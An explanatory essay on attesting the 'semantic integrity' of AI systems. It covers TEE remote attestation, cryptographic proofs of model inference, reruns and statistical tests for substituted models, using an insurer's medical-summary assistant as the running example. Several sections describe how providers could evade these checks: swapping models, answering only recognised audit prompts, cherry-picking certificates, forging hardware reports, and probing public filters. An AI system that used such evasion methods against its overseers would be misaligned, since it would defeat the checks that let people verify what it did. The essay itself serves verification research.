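# Can the Semantic Integrity of AI Systems Be Attested, and Why Can Vendors Not Yet Certify It?

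## What it would mean to attest semantic integrity

An AI system has semantic integrity if it interprets its inputs correctly and its outputs mean what they should. Computer security has long used a narrower idea of integrity, which requires only that nobody has altered the data or the code. Engineers have good tools for checking this, such as the digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Attesting semantic integrity would mean vouching for the wider property with evidence that someone other than the system's maker can check. How far anyone can do this for a generative AI model is unsettled.

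Suppose a vendor wants to sell an insurer an assistant that summarises medical records. A claimant's record might run to 140 pages of clinic letters, lab results and nurses' notes. The assistant reduces it to one page, and a claims handler decides the case largely from that page. Before signing, the insurer asks for proof that the summaries are faithful to the records. The vendor may well have test scores, a security audit and a signed report from its servers, but it is much less clear whether any of these proves faithfulness.

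The vendor may also not have made the model that writes the text. The model developer is the company that trained the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A vendor can build on another company's model by renting access to it. The vendor's software sends the record and some instructions over a network and receives text back. Such a vendor never holds the weights, so it cannot compute their digest, let alone study them. Anything it tells the insurer about the model itself comes from the developer.

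### How a language model writes a summary

Training fixes the weights. In use, the model works from a context, which is everything it reads before answering: the instructions, the record, and any documents or tool results that the vendor's software adds. Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the weights and the context the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the summary ends. If x is the context and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

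p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the summary matches the record. Training makes faithful wording likely, often very likely, but this is not the same as checking each sentence against the source. Suppose page 87 of the record reads "mother diabetic, patient not". A summary that lists diabetes among the patient's conditions should be improbable, but it is still possible. The software could always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. That would reduce variation between runs, but if the most likely wording were wrong, the summary would be wrong every time. The vendor could also have a second model check the draft, but that model would produce its verdict by the same procedure.

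In this example, the weights are the ones the developer shipped, and nobody has tampered with the record or the server. Yet the system wrongly reports that the claimant has a disease.

Errors of this sort can also depend on subject matter in ways a buyer would not guess. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested models on counting the items in a list and found that accuracy varied with what the items meant, though this should make no difference to the count. Agents with a Python tool that could do the counting were more accurate, but the gap between kinds of item was wider. This result does not carry over directly to summarising, but it is a reason to treat a good score on orthopaedic records as weak evidence about psychiatric ones.

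### Three uses of the word "attestation"

Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification. Attestation there means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. A note adds that the statement does not by itself give any legal guarantee. *Conformity assessment* explains a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The definition therefore assumes that somebody has written down what the thing being attested is supposed to do, and this is the difficulty with semantic integrity. Within this general definition, three professions use "attestation" to mean rather different things.

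In computer security, attestation usually means remote attestation, a signed report from a computer's hardware about which software the computer loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party (here the insurer) decides what to do. It describes the outcome as a system in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whoever writes the policy decides what counts as good.

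Accountants use "attestation" to mean a professional's opinion. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, covers engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on subject matter that is another party's responsibility. The accountant works under professional rules, and the insurer would rely on the accountant's judgment as much as on the evidence.

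An attestation can also be a vendor's own signed statement. Under the Biden administration, US federal agencies had to obtain a self-attestation on a common form from software producers before using certain third-party software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports that the White House budget office dropped the mandate on January 23, 2026 and left each agency to set its own assurance requirements.

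In the international vocabulary, a supplier's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and only an independent third party can issue a "certification". Strictly speaking, a vendor therefore cannot certify its own assistant, however good the evidence, although people in commerce use the word that way. The vocabulary also counts both designers and providers as first parties, so if the developer assures the vendor that the model is reliable and the vendor passes this on to the insurer, the insurer has two first-party statements and no independent one.

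### Semantic integrity before AI

The phrase "semantic integrity" is about fifty years older than its use for AI agents. Hammer and McLeod (1975), in *Semantic Integrity in a Relational Data Base System*, proposed a facility for writing constraints on a database's state at any moment and on the changes it permits. In a hospital's database, a constraint on state might be that no discharge date precedes the admission date, and a constraint on changes might be that no patient's status goes from dead to living. Eswaran and Chamberlin (1975), in *Functional Specifications of Subsystem for Database Integrity*, let users define correctness for their database through assertions.

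McLeod (1976), in *High Level Expression of Semantic Integrity Specifications*, described a subsystem that checks data against written specifications and acts on violations. Under McLeod's definition, semantic integrity fails when the database stops representing a legitimate configuration of whatever it models, but the software could only compare the data with the rules. For example, a birth date that is wrong by a year but otherwise plausible satisfies every rule anyone is likely to write.

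Attestation shifted toward meaning in 2004 with *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004). Haldar and colleagues argued that a relying party wants to know how a remote program behaves, but the hardware report only identifies which program is running. The relying party has to trust the software's vendor for everything else. They proposed a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs the program and can analyse or watch it. Ordinary remote attestation covers everything up to and including this layer, which then checks the program against a policy that the relying party sends as code.

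They tried this on a file-sharing protocol in which machines accepted each other's claims without checking them. The policy code checked every outgoing message to confirm that a machine announcing an address was announcing its own, and that a machine offering a file had it. Five thousand message exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. In a second trial, a project searching for large prime numbers tested the arithmetic precision and speed of volunteers' computers before giving them work.

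In the same year, IBM researchers Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) reached a similar idea by another route in *Property Attestation*. They objected that reporting a machine's exact software exposes its whole configuration and forces the checking party to know every acceptable combination. They proposed a proxy that translates the measured software into security properties, such as the absence of certain vulnerabilities, using certificates that others have issued for the components. They also noted that a checking party may believe a distributor about which files belong to which product without accepting its word that the product is secure. The insurer could reasonably take the same attitude to a vendor that knows exactly which model it rents.

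Researchers saw limits in these proposals early on. Bechtold, in a 2005 post also titled *Semantic Remote Attestation*, left open whether the virtual machine could supply everything a relying party needs to know. He also pointed out that the method works only for Java and similar languages, whose compiled code keeps a lot of high-level structure. A file of weights has no named methods or declared types for an analyser to use. Dietrich, Pirker and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach for Establishing Trust Relationships between Remote Platforms*, observed that every mechanism then available, including the property-based ones, still relied on measuring the underlying software stack.

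The work closest to today's phrase "semantic integrity" concerned operating systems. Intruders had learned to hide a running program by unlinking it from the list that administrators' tools consult, without changing any code. Digests can't detect this because the list changes constantly in normal operation. *An Architecture for Specification-Based Detection of Semantic Integrity Violations* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which an expert models the relevant data and the constraints it must satisfy. One constraint was that any process running on the processor must appear in the list of all tasks. A separate monitoring card read the machine's memory and tested the constraints. It caught both attacks the researchers tried, with no false alarms. They acknowledged that false alarms and missed attacks would reflect the specification more than the system. An operating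 system keeps several hundred such data structures, and the expert might overlook any of them.

By 2009 researchers had combined the two lines of work. Baiardi (2009), in *Invariant Evaluation through Introspection for Proving Security Properties*, ran a process in one virtual machine and used a second to check its state at every system call against invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. A related design from Baiardi and colleagues that year measured semantic integrity for remote attestation. A remote server chose which checks to run and how often, and received the results.

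In each of these systems, a person defined correctness beforehand in a form that a machine could test. "Semantic" meant checking that the bytes satisfied those rules, not just that they were the right bytes.

### The definition of 2025

Raghavan and Schneier (2025) use the phrase more broadly in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay mostly about AI agents that must read untrusted material. They call for semantic integrity, which they describe as "verifying not just data but interpretation", and ask, "How do you sign semantics?" A few months earlier, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer had called for input, processing, storage and contextual integrity, a list that does not include interpretation.

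The older meaning persists, even in Schneier's own usage. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) quotes a talk in which Schneier describes integrity as "about being correct" and, in the next sentence, as the guarantee that nobody will alter the data. These meanings differ for the claimant with the invented diabetes, whose record could be wrong even if nobody had altered it.

A vendor can already put a digital signature under the sentence "this summary is faithful", but the signature only binds the vendor to the sentence, which is roughly what Haldar and colleagues had said about certificates for ordinary programs. The hard part is checking the sentence before signing it, which requires a specification. "Every running process is in the list" is a specification that settles every case, whereas "faithful" has to cover misstatement, omission and emphasis, and what counts as an omission depends on what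 the claims staff have to decide. Raghavan and Schneier neither offer a specification nor prove that one is impossible, and they leave open whether the architecture of current AI permits integrity at all.

*Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) can fill part of the gap by applying the database idea to language models. The team developed its design goals with Rhode Island Hospital, and the paper's example is very close to the insurer's. A query extracts lab results from health records and summarises each patient's history, and the person writing the query declares that both must be "grounded". For the extracts, software checks that the text occurs exactly in the record. For the summary, grounded means factually consistent with the record, and a language model or a fact-checking model does the check, either of which can be wrong. The sample query also tells the system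 to retry a failed summary once, then use it even if it fails again. That may be a sensible default for a research query over thousands of patients, but an insurer would want to know about it.

Later designs divide the work in the same way, leaving questions of meaning to a fallible judge. In *PRIME* (2026), an agent may attest that a text supports a statement only if it has read the text and quotes at least eight characters of it verbatim. Ordinary code checks the quotation, and in one run it rejected 72 of 370 attempts, all for inexact quotation. In a variant, the same model then judges, in a fresh context, whether the text establishes the statement. *Sapien* (2026), which enforces policies on agents, also uses a language model to judge whether an emailed summary is faithful. The model's answer can only narrow what the agent may do, so fooling the model cannot give the agent new permissions.

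Even with a more formal definition, someone has to judge what is relevant to the task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes "judgment integrity", a condition covering every task-irrelevant perturbation, so that adversarial material in what an agent reads should not sway its reasoning. But relevance depends on the task. For example, a line about smoking makes no difference to a claim for a broken wrist but may decide a claim for lung disease.

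### Five claims inside one request

The insurer's single request contains at least five separate claims, and a vendor might be able to prove some of them but have no evidence for the rest.

| Claim | What the vendor would be stating about one summary | Is it about meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The weights on the server match the digest of the model named in the contract | No |
| Execution | Those weights, and no substitute, generated this summary | No |
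| Context | The model received this claimant's record, the agreed instructions and nothing else | In part |
| Output | The summary agrees with the record and omits nothing that bears on the case | Yes |
| Process | The model reached the summary by interpreting the record correctly | Yes |

A server can store the approved model while a cheaper one answers the requests, so evidence that a model is installed doesn't show that it is the one running. Evidence of what ran also doesn't necessarily show what context the agent was given. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system whose hardware signs a report that a particular safety filter ran. In the version where the agent requests the report itself, the signed data leave out the user's input, so the report is not evidence of what the agent had read.

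The context claim is mechanical as long as it concerns bytes, since a digest of the input would identify exactly what the model received. It becomes semantic once the vendor's software picks 30 of the 140 pages to give the model, because someone then has to judge whether the other 110 mattered.

The output and process claims are both about meaning, but each can be true without the other. A model might write "no known drug allergies" because most records contain that phrase, without being influenced by the relevant page. If the claimant has no allergies, the output claim is true and the process claim is false, but the model might write the same phrase for the next claimant, who may be allergic to penicillin. The insurer's word "faithful" refers to output. Raghavan and Schneier's "interpretation" sounds more like process, so evidence that satisfied the insurer might not satisfy them.

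An insurer has to rely on summaries that nobody has checked, most of them not yet written, so it has reason to care how the assistant produces them. If its staff checked every summary against the record, the process wouldn't matter, but they would have little use for the assistant. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms a claim about results already obtained, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A vendor can verify last month's summaries by having a doctor read a sample of them. For next month's, it needs some reason to expect the same behaviour on records the doctor never saw. Knowing how the model arrives at its summaries would be such a reason, and a vendor without that knowledge has to argue from the sample.

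## Hardware and cryptographic proofs of which model ran

A vendor can already prove the claims that don't concern meaning in several ways: these claims are installation, execution and the part of the context claim that covers bytes. The most practical way requires the insurer to trust a chip maker. The others cost more or need access that customers of closed models rarely get.

### How remote attestation works

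A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with this feature, and Amazon's cloud offers shielded machines called Nitro Enclaves.

Suppose the vendor runs its assistant in a TEE and the insurer wants to know what is running there. The hardware computes a digest of the software when it loads. The insurer sends a fresh random number. The hardware puts the software digest, the random number and any data the program adds (such as a digest of one record and its summary) into a report, and signs the report with a key tied to the chip. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the recipient: the signature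 must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, the software digest must match an approved value, and the random number must be the one just sent. The third check prevents the vendor from replaying an old report.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the procedure on a software imitation of a security chip. The checking program accepted a good report, detected a change to the digest that stood for the model, detected an old report sent in answer to a new random number, and rejected a forged result attached to a genuine report. The trial used no real chip or model file, so it tested the logic and not the security of any hardware. Sokolov warns that the report covers the model only if the operator has arranged for the hardware to measure the model file along with the rest of the software, which not every operator does. An insurer could therefore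 receive a valid report about the server's software that contains nothing about the weights.

The comparison with an approved value also has a weakness, because the insurer may have to rely on the developer for that value. The insurer can compute the digest itself if the software is public, but only the developer can if the weights are secret. According to *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), the insurer then learns only that "something with this digest" is running.

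### Tying a test score to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for attaching a test score to the digest. It is meant for a developer who won't show its weights, an auditor who won't show its test questions, and a user who trusts neither. Each of the protocol's three stages runs in its own enclave (a TEE's shielded area).

In the optional first stage, the developer sends its encrypted model M to an enclave, which quantises it, storing the weights with fewer bits to produce a smaller version M_q. The enclave then publishes a signed statement linking the digests of M and M_q.

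In the second stage, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that hostile code in either upload cannot interfere with the signing. The test yields a single result R, and the enclave publishes a signed statement that binds R to the digests of the model, the code and the data.

The third stage serves users. A new enclave fetches the earlier statements from the public log, loads the model and aborts if the model's digest differs from the logged one. For each prompt p, it returns a reply x and a signature covering the model's digest, p, x and R. If the vendor used this protocol, the insurer could confirm that a given summary came from the same model that scored R on a named test.

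Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
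|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

According to the paper's introduction, the enclave takes 2.2 times as long as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as long as a GPU. The first figure is 5.80 / 2.61, but the second is 2.61 / 0.12, which compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave takes about 48 times as long as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). At 1.84 tokens per second, a one-page summary of 500 tokens would take four and a half minutes.

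Most of that 48-fold overhead comes from running without a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves did not offer one. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production system on GPUs with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Larger models would still be a problem because the GPU TEEs they considered could not span several GPUs.

They acknowledge that everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and that a determined user might still extract the model by prompting it. They also acknowledge that the published protocols leave out the replay protections a real system would need.

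The signed statement from the optional first stage shows only that the small model, M_q, was made from the full model, M. It doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the paper should be more skeptical of its claim that this stage lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the small one is a valid approximation. In the paper's own table, the small model scores 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, a gap the paper attributes to precision and context size. Whether any such score predicts faithful medical summaries is a separate question about the test.

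### Certifying a property of secret weights

Imamura assumes a more hostile setting, in which the developer itself may supply false digests or certificates. The proposal revives the property-based attestation of 2004, but the older schemes required someone to inspect the software and vouch for it. In Imamura's proposal, an auditing program does this instead, running in a TEE and open to inspection by anyone.

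The auditing program computes a digest of the secret material, runs the agreed checks, and signs a certificate containing the digest, the settings of the checks and the verdict. The verdict then applies to any machine that proves it is running something with the same digest. For a language model, the secret material would be the file of weights, and the verdict might be a score for resisting malicious instructions. The server software would be public, so the insurer could trust it to report the digest of whatever weights it loaded. If that digest matched the one in the certificate, the insurer could accept the score without seeing the weights.

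One audit can serve any number of deployments, including ones on a different maker's hardware. If someone later finds a flaw in the platform that produced the certificate, the chip maker revokes it and the developer must repeat the audit on repaired hardware.

Imamura only outlines the language-model case. The working prototype runs a security scanner on Python scripts, which is much easier than testing a large model on a GPU.

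The framework does not define what a verdict means, and Imamura leaves the quality of the checks to the insurer's judgment. The developer also chooses which certificates to show. If a developer runs 20 independent faithfulness tests, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a flattering result by luck, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such result, and the certificate for it would be genuine. Imamura's remedy is for the relying party to say in advance which audit it requires, and an insurer offering a large contract could probably insist on this.

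### Proving that a filter ran

Neither design helps much if the vendor rents its model, because the weights are on someone else's server. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system closer to that vendor's situation. Its enclave runs the developer's agent behind a public safety filter, and the agent calls its language model, GPT-5.1, over the network. The hardware measures only the filter and the code around it, so the agent's design stays private.

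The system caught all the tampering its designers simulated, including all 10 changes to the filter's code and all 100 changes to the reply. Running inside the enclave made responses about 34% slower on average. Producing a signed report took a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent, but still only $0.19 an hour.

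The paper stresses that the system is not proof of safety. One filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a standard dataset. The other, a fact-checker called Loki, is closer to what the insurer wants. It caught 81% of false claims, so about one in five would have passed with a valid proof attached. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful content against it until some gets through. A bug in the attested code might also let the agent skip the filter.

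In the experiments, Llama Guard itself ran on an outside service that the enclave called over the network. The signed report therefore shows that the public code sent the text to that service and acted on the answer, but not which model produced the answer. Under the paper's design, the verifier decides whether to trust such services. The vendor with a rented model would be in the same position, since its enclave could prove that it sent the whole record to the developer's service, but not what the service did with it.

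### Who holds the machine

All of these designs rely on the signing key staying inside the chip. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestation reports, using equipment that Imamura prices at under $1,000. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after the attack, Intel maintains its position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

How much this matters depends on who runs the machine. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, TEE makers aim to protect a program even from someone who controls all the other software on the computer. That suits a vendor that rents space in a distant data centre and can log in to the server but cannot touch it. The insurer wants attestation in case the vendor is dishonest, but Intel's exclusion applies to the attacks that a dishonest vendor could carry out if it kept the server in its own building and could open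 the case.

Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company. This is sensible for a small vendor but harder to arrange when the model developer is itself a cloud company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But the secret weights then leak if any one of those platforms fails.

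However, forging a report is fraud, and a vendor in a commercial relationship has a lot to lose by it. Carelessness is probably a more common problem. Schnabl and colleagues point out that attestation also detects when a company accidentally deploys the wrong model version, and the physical attacks hardly matter for this purpose.

### Cryptographic proofs

An insurer that doesn't want to trust a chip maker can ask for a mathematical proof. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights W. The server later answers a prompt x, using a random seed r, and attaches a proof that the answer y satisfies

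y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof without having W and without repeating the computation. If checking it also reveals nothing about W, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck, a method from 1992, to check billions of multiplications without redoing them. Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums of products, and sumcheck verifies claims about sums. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g, summed over all 2ⁿ ways of setting n variables to 0 or 1, equals H. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X), which is supposed to be the same sum with the first variable left as X. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H, picks a random number r₁ and asks the prover to justify the value s₁(r₁) in the same way, using the second variable. After n rounds, the verifier has only one value of g left to check, at a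 point the prover could not predict.

A prover who lied about H has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier misses the lie in a round only if it picks one of those points. If the random numbers come from a set of size N, the probability of this happening in at least one of the n rounds is at most nd/N. In Sable, N is about 2¹²⁴. Solberg puts the whole system's error per round at 2⁻¹⁰³.

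Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. In April 2026 Bicakci still described them as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. By November at least three systems had produced proofs for models of that size or larger, although one of them, VerInf, needed more than 14 hours.

| System | Model | Tokens covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 seconds |
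| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | 14.3 hours |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |

The first row is from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used ordinary processors and a model with under a billion weights. The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the VerInf time from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The rows differ in hardware and in what each system proves, so they show a trend but don't rank the systems.

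The AI company Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB and that an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. It also reports that producing proofs took 72 times as much GPU time as normal processing of the same text in typical runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

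Sable's overhead is lower, at 41 to 50 times, and Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which works out at $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in 2025 to run a model a quarter of the size in an enclave. The comparison is rough because their enclave had no GPU, but these proofs are no longer too expensive for a document that affects an insurance claim.

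Other limits matter more for the insurer. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, so a 140-page record would fit only if its pages averaged no more than about 117 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens. By default, it proves only one token of the reply. It can check every token, but against a looser standard than whether each was the model's first choice. Solberg notes that a reply cut short still passes FlashProve's check, so a summary could pass without its final paragraph, perhaps the one listing allergies. Sable covers the whole reply and the rule for when to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

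Both systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. Language models usually compute with rounded decimals, but the proofs require whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A vendor who wanted such proofs would have to serve the whole-number model, and anyone who had tested the original would need to repeat the tests on the new version.

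In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the normal model unchanged and proving random samples of its computation. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of missing all the bad work is (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song assumes that a cheating provider might make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a sample that misses the bad work, and wants the provider's overall chance of success to be below 2⁻⁴⁰. With σ = 0.5, 105 samples are enough, because 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all.

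The weakness is the choice of threshold, σ. Under the default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic cheating, such as using a cheaper model, spoils nearly all the computation. That reasoning works for a customer who fears being overcharged, but not for medical summaries, where deleting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning and still fall far below either threshold. Song lists small edits to the output among the things the system does not protect against.

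Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. But developers have their own reason to want this kind of proof, because it would expose tampering by insiders (*AViD Workshop 2026*).

### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights can rerun the model instead of relying on a proof. But the second run often produces different text, even if the software always picks the most likely token, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of additions on a server often depends on how many requests it is handling.

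The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that token may then change. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study that ran the same models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answers differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. For the insurer, a mismatch between two runs is therefore not, by itself, evidence of cheating.

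Engineers can remove much of the variation. The company Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on the number of requests, though they make matrix multiplication roughly 20% slower. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach. A verifier using the same type of GPU and the same software can then demand an exact match. *EigenAI* (2026) bases a service on such matches, with independent operators re-running disputed answers. The service requires every bit to agree because otherwise nobody could tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one.

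Companies use several kinds of GPU and their own software, so according to *DiFR*, verifiers will probably still need statistical checks that tolerate small numerical differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents one such check. The server sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and the verifier recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. This method detects changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision, even across different types of GPU.

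When the software draws tokens at random, the verifier also needs the random seed. Song points out that customers of closed models can't see the seed, the weights or the provider's hidden instructions. The developer could give an auditor appointed by the insurer this access, but the insurer would then have to send the auditor the claimants' medical records.

### Testing for a substituted model

A customer without this access can still send questions and study the answers. Services do sometimes substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that offered access to well-known models and had appeared in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints the auditors tested, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity.

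*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests work against a provider who is trying to evade them. It treats the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. The provider is honest if its answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's for every prompt the customer might send. Otherwise, it has substituted something.

Asking the model its name is the crudest test. Models usually identify their family and maker correctly but not their size or precision, and a hidden instruction to give another name defeated the test in most cases. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model from its style. Earlier work had told different model families apart with about 98% accuracy, but these classifiers were only about 50% accurate at telling a model from its quantised version, no better than guessing.

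A more careful test compares two collections of answers statistically. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which texts a and b have the same token. If P is the advertised model's distribution and Q the provider's, the test estimates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent answers from P, and y and y′ are independent answers from Q. If P and Q are identical, the three terms cancel. For the smaller models, though, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time and usually closer to 5%. The test also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, so at that level it was close to useless. It did better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

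A provider can also recognise audit questions and answer only those with the genuine model. An insurer would be much harder to fool if it checked ordinary claims picked at random instead of a public set of test records. Cai and colleagues found that tests are more reliable when the provider reveals the probabilities the model gave its tokens, but in March 2025 several providers revealed none. The researchers saw TEEs as the way to get stronger guarantees.

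Guan proposes a simpler method, in which the provider signs each request together with its reply. The signature exposes a reseller who edits an answer or cuts it short. Guan says it does not prove that the answer is true, rule out hidden instructions or show which weights ran. Song objects that such receipts come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A receipt would still help an insurer in a dispute, because the provider could not deny having sent the summary.

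### A perfect proof of a wrong summary

Suppose someone solved all of these problems, so that the proof adds no overhead, hides the weights, and covers the normal model, all 140 pages and every token of the summary. The insurer applies it to the claimant whose record reads "mother diabetic, patient not" but whose summary lists diabetes. The proof still passes, because the agreed weights did produce that summary from that record, those instructions and the agreed seed. In terms of the earlier formula, the proof shows that the summary is a genuine draw from p(y | x), but such a draw can still be false. Bicakci, writing about grant applications, also concedes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

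The proof would still be useful because it would rule out a swapped model, an altered record and an edited summary, so the insurer would know that the model itself had made the mistake. It would also let evidence about the model carry over from one month to the next. If a doctor had checked 500 summaries, the insurer would know that the same weights were writing the new ones, and could assess the doctor's sample without first having to decide whether to trust the vendor. The sample would still not establish that any particular unchecked summary was correct. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly notes that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

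These methods can prove more than which model ran. Imamura treats a TEE's report as proof that a known program has decided some relation between public and secret data, and the relation can be any that a program can decide. A vendor could prove that a quotation in the summary appears word for word in the record, or that a fact-checking model processed both and classified the summary as accurate, although that classification might be wrong. To prove that the summary is faithful, the vendor would first need a program that decides, for any record and any summary, whether the record supports every statement in the summary and the summary omits nothing important.

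## What theory says can be proved about outputs

A program that could judge any summary would let the vendor check its output one document at a time. A stronger guarantee would cover every summary in advance. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of such a guarantee:

for every input x in X, P(f(x)) holds

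Here f is the function that the network computes, X is the set of permitted inputs, and P is a property that every output must have. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input in X, including those nobody has tried. The insurer would want X to include every medical record of up to 140 pages. P would have to compare the summary with the record, so it would depend on the input x as well as the output f(x). If the software draws tokens at random, the guarantee has to cover every possible draw or put an upper bound on the probability of a bad one.

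### Bounding the outputs of a small network

Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A small network, adapted from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, is enough to show how they work. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and computes

u = max(0, a + b)
v = max(0, a − b)
z = u + v

Many networks use the max(0, …) step, known as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the property to prove is that z never exceeds 3.

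The method that needs the least computation carries a range of possible values through each step. Since a + b lies between −2 and 2, u lies between 0 and 2, and so does v. Their sum z therefore lies between 0 and 4. That range is correct but too wide to prove the property, so the verifier returns "unknown". The method treats u and v as independent, although u reaches 2 only when b = 1 and v only when b = −1.

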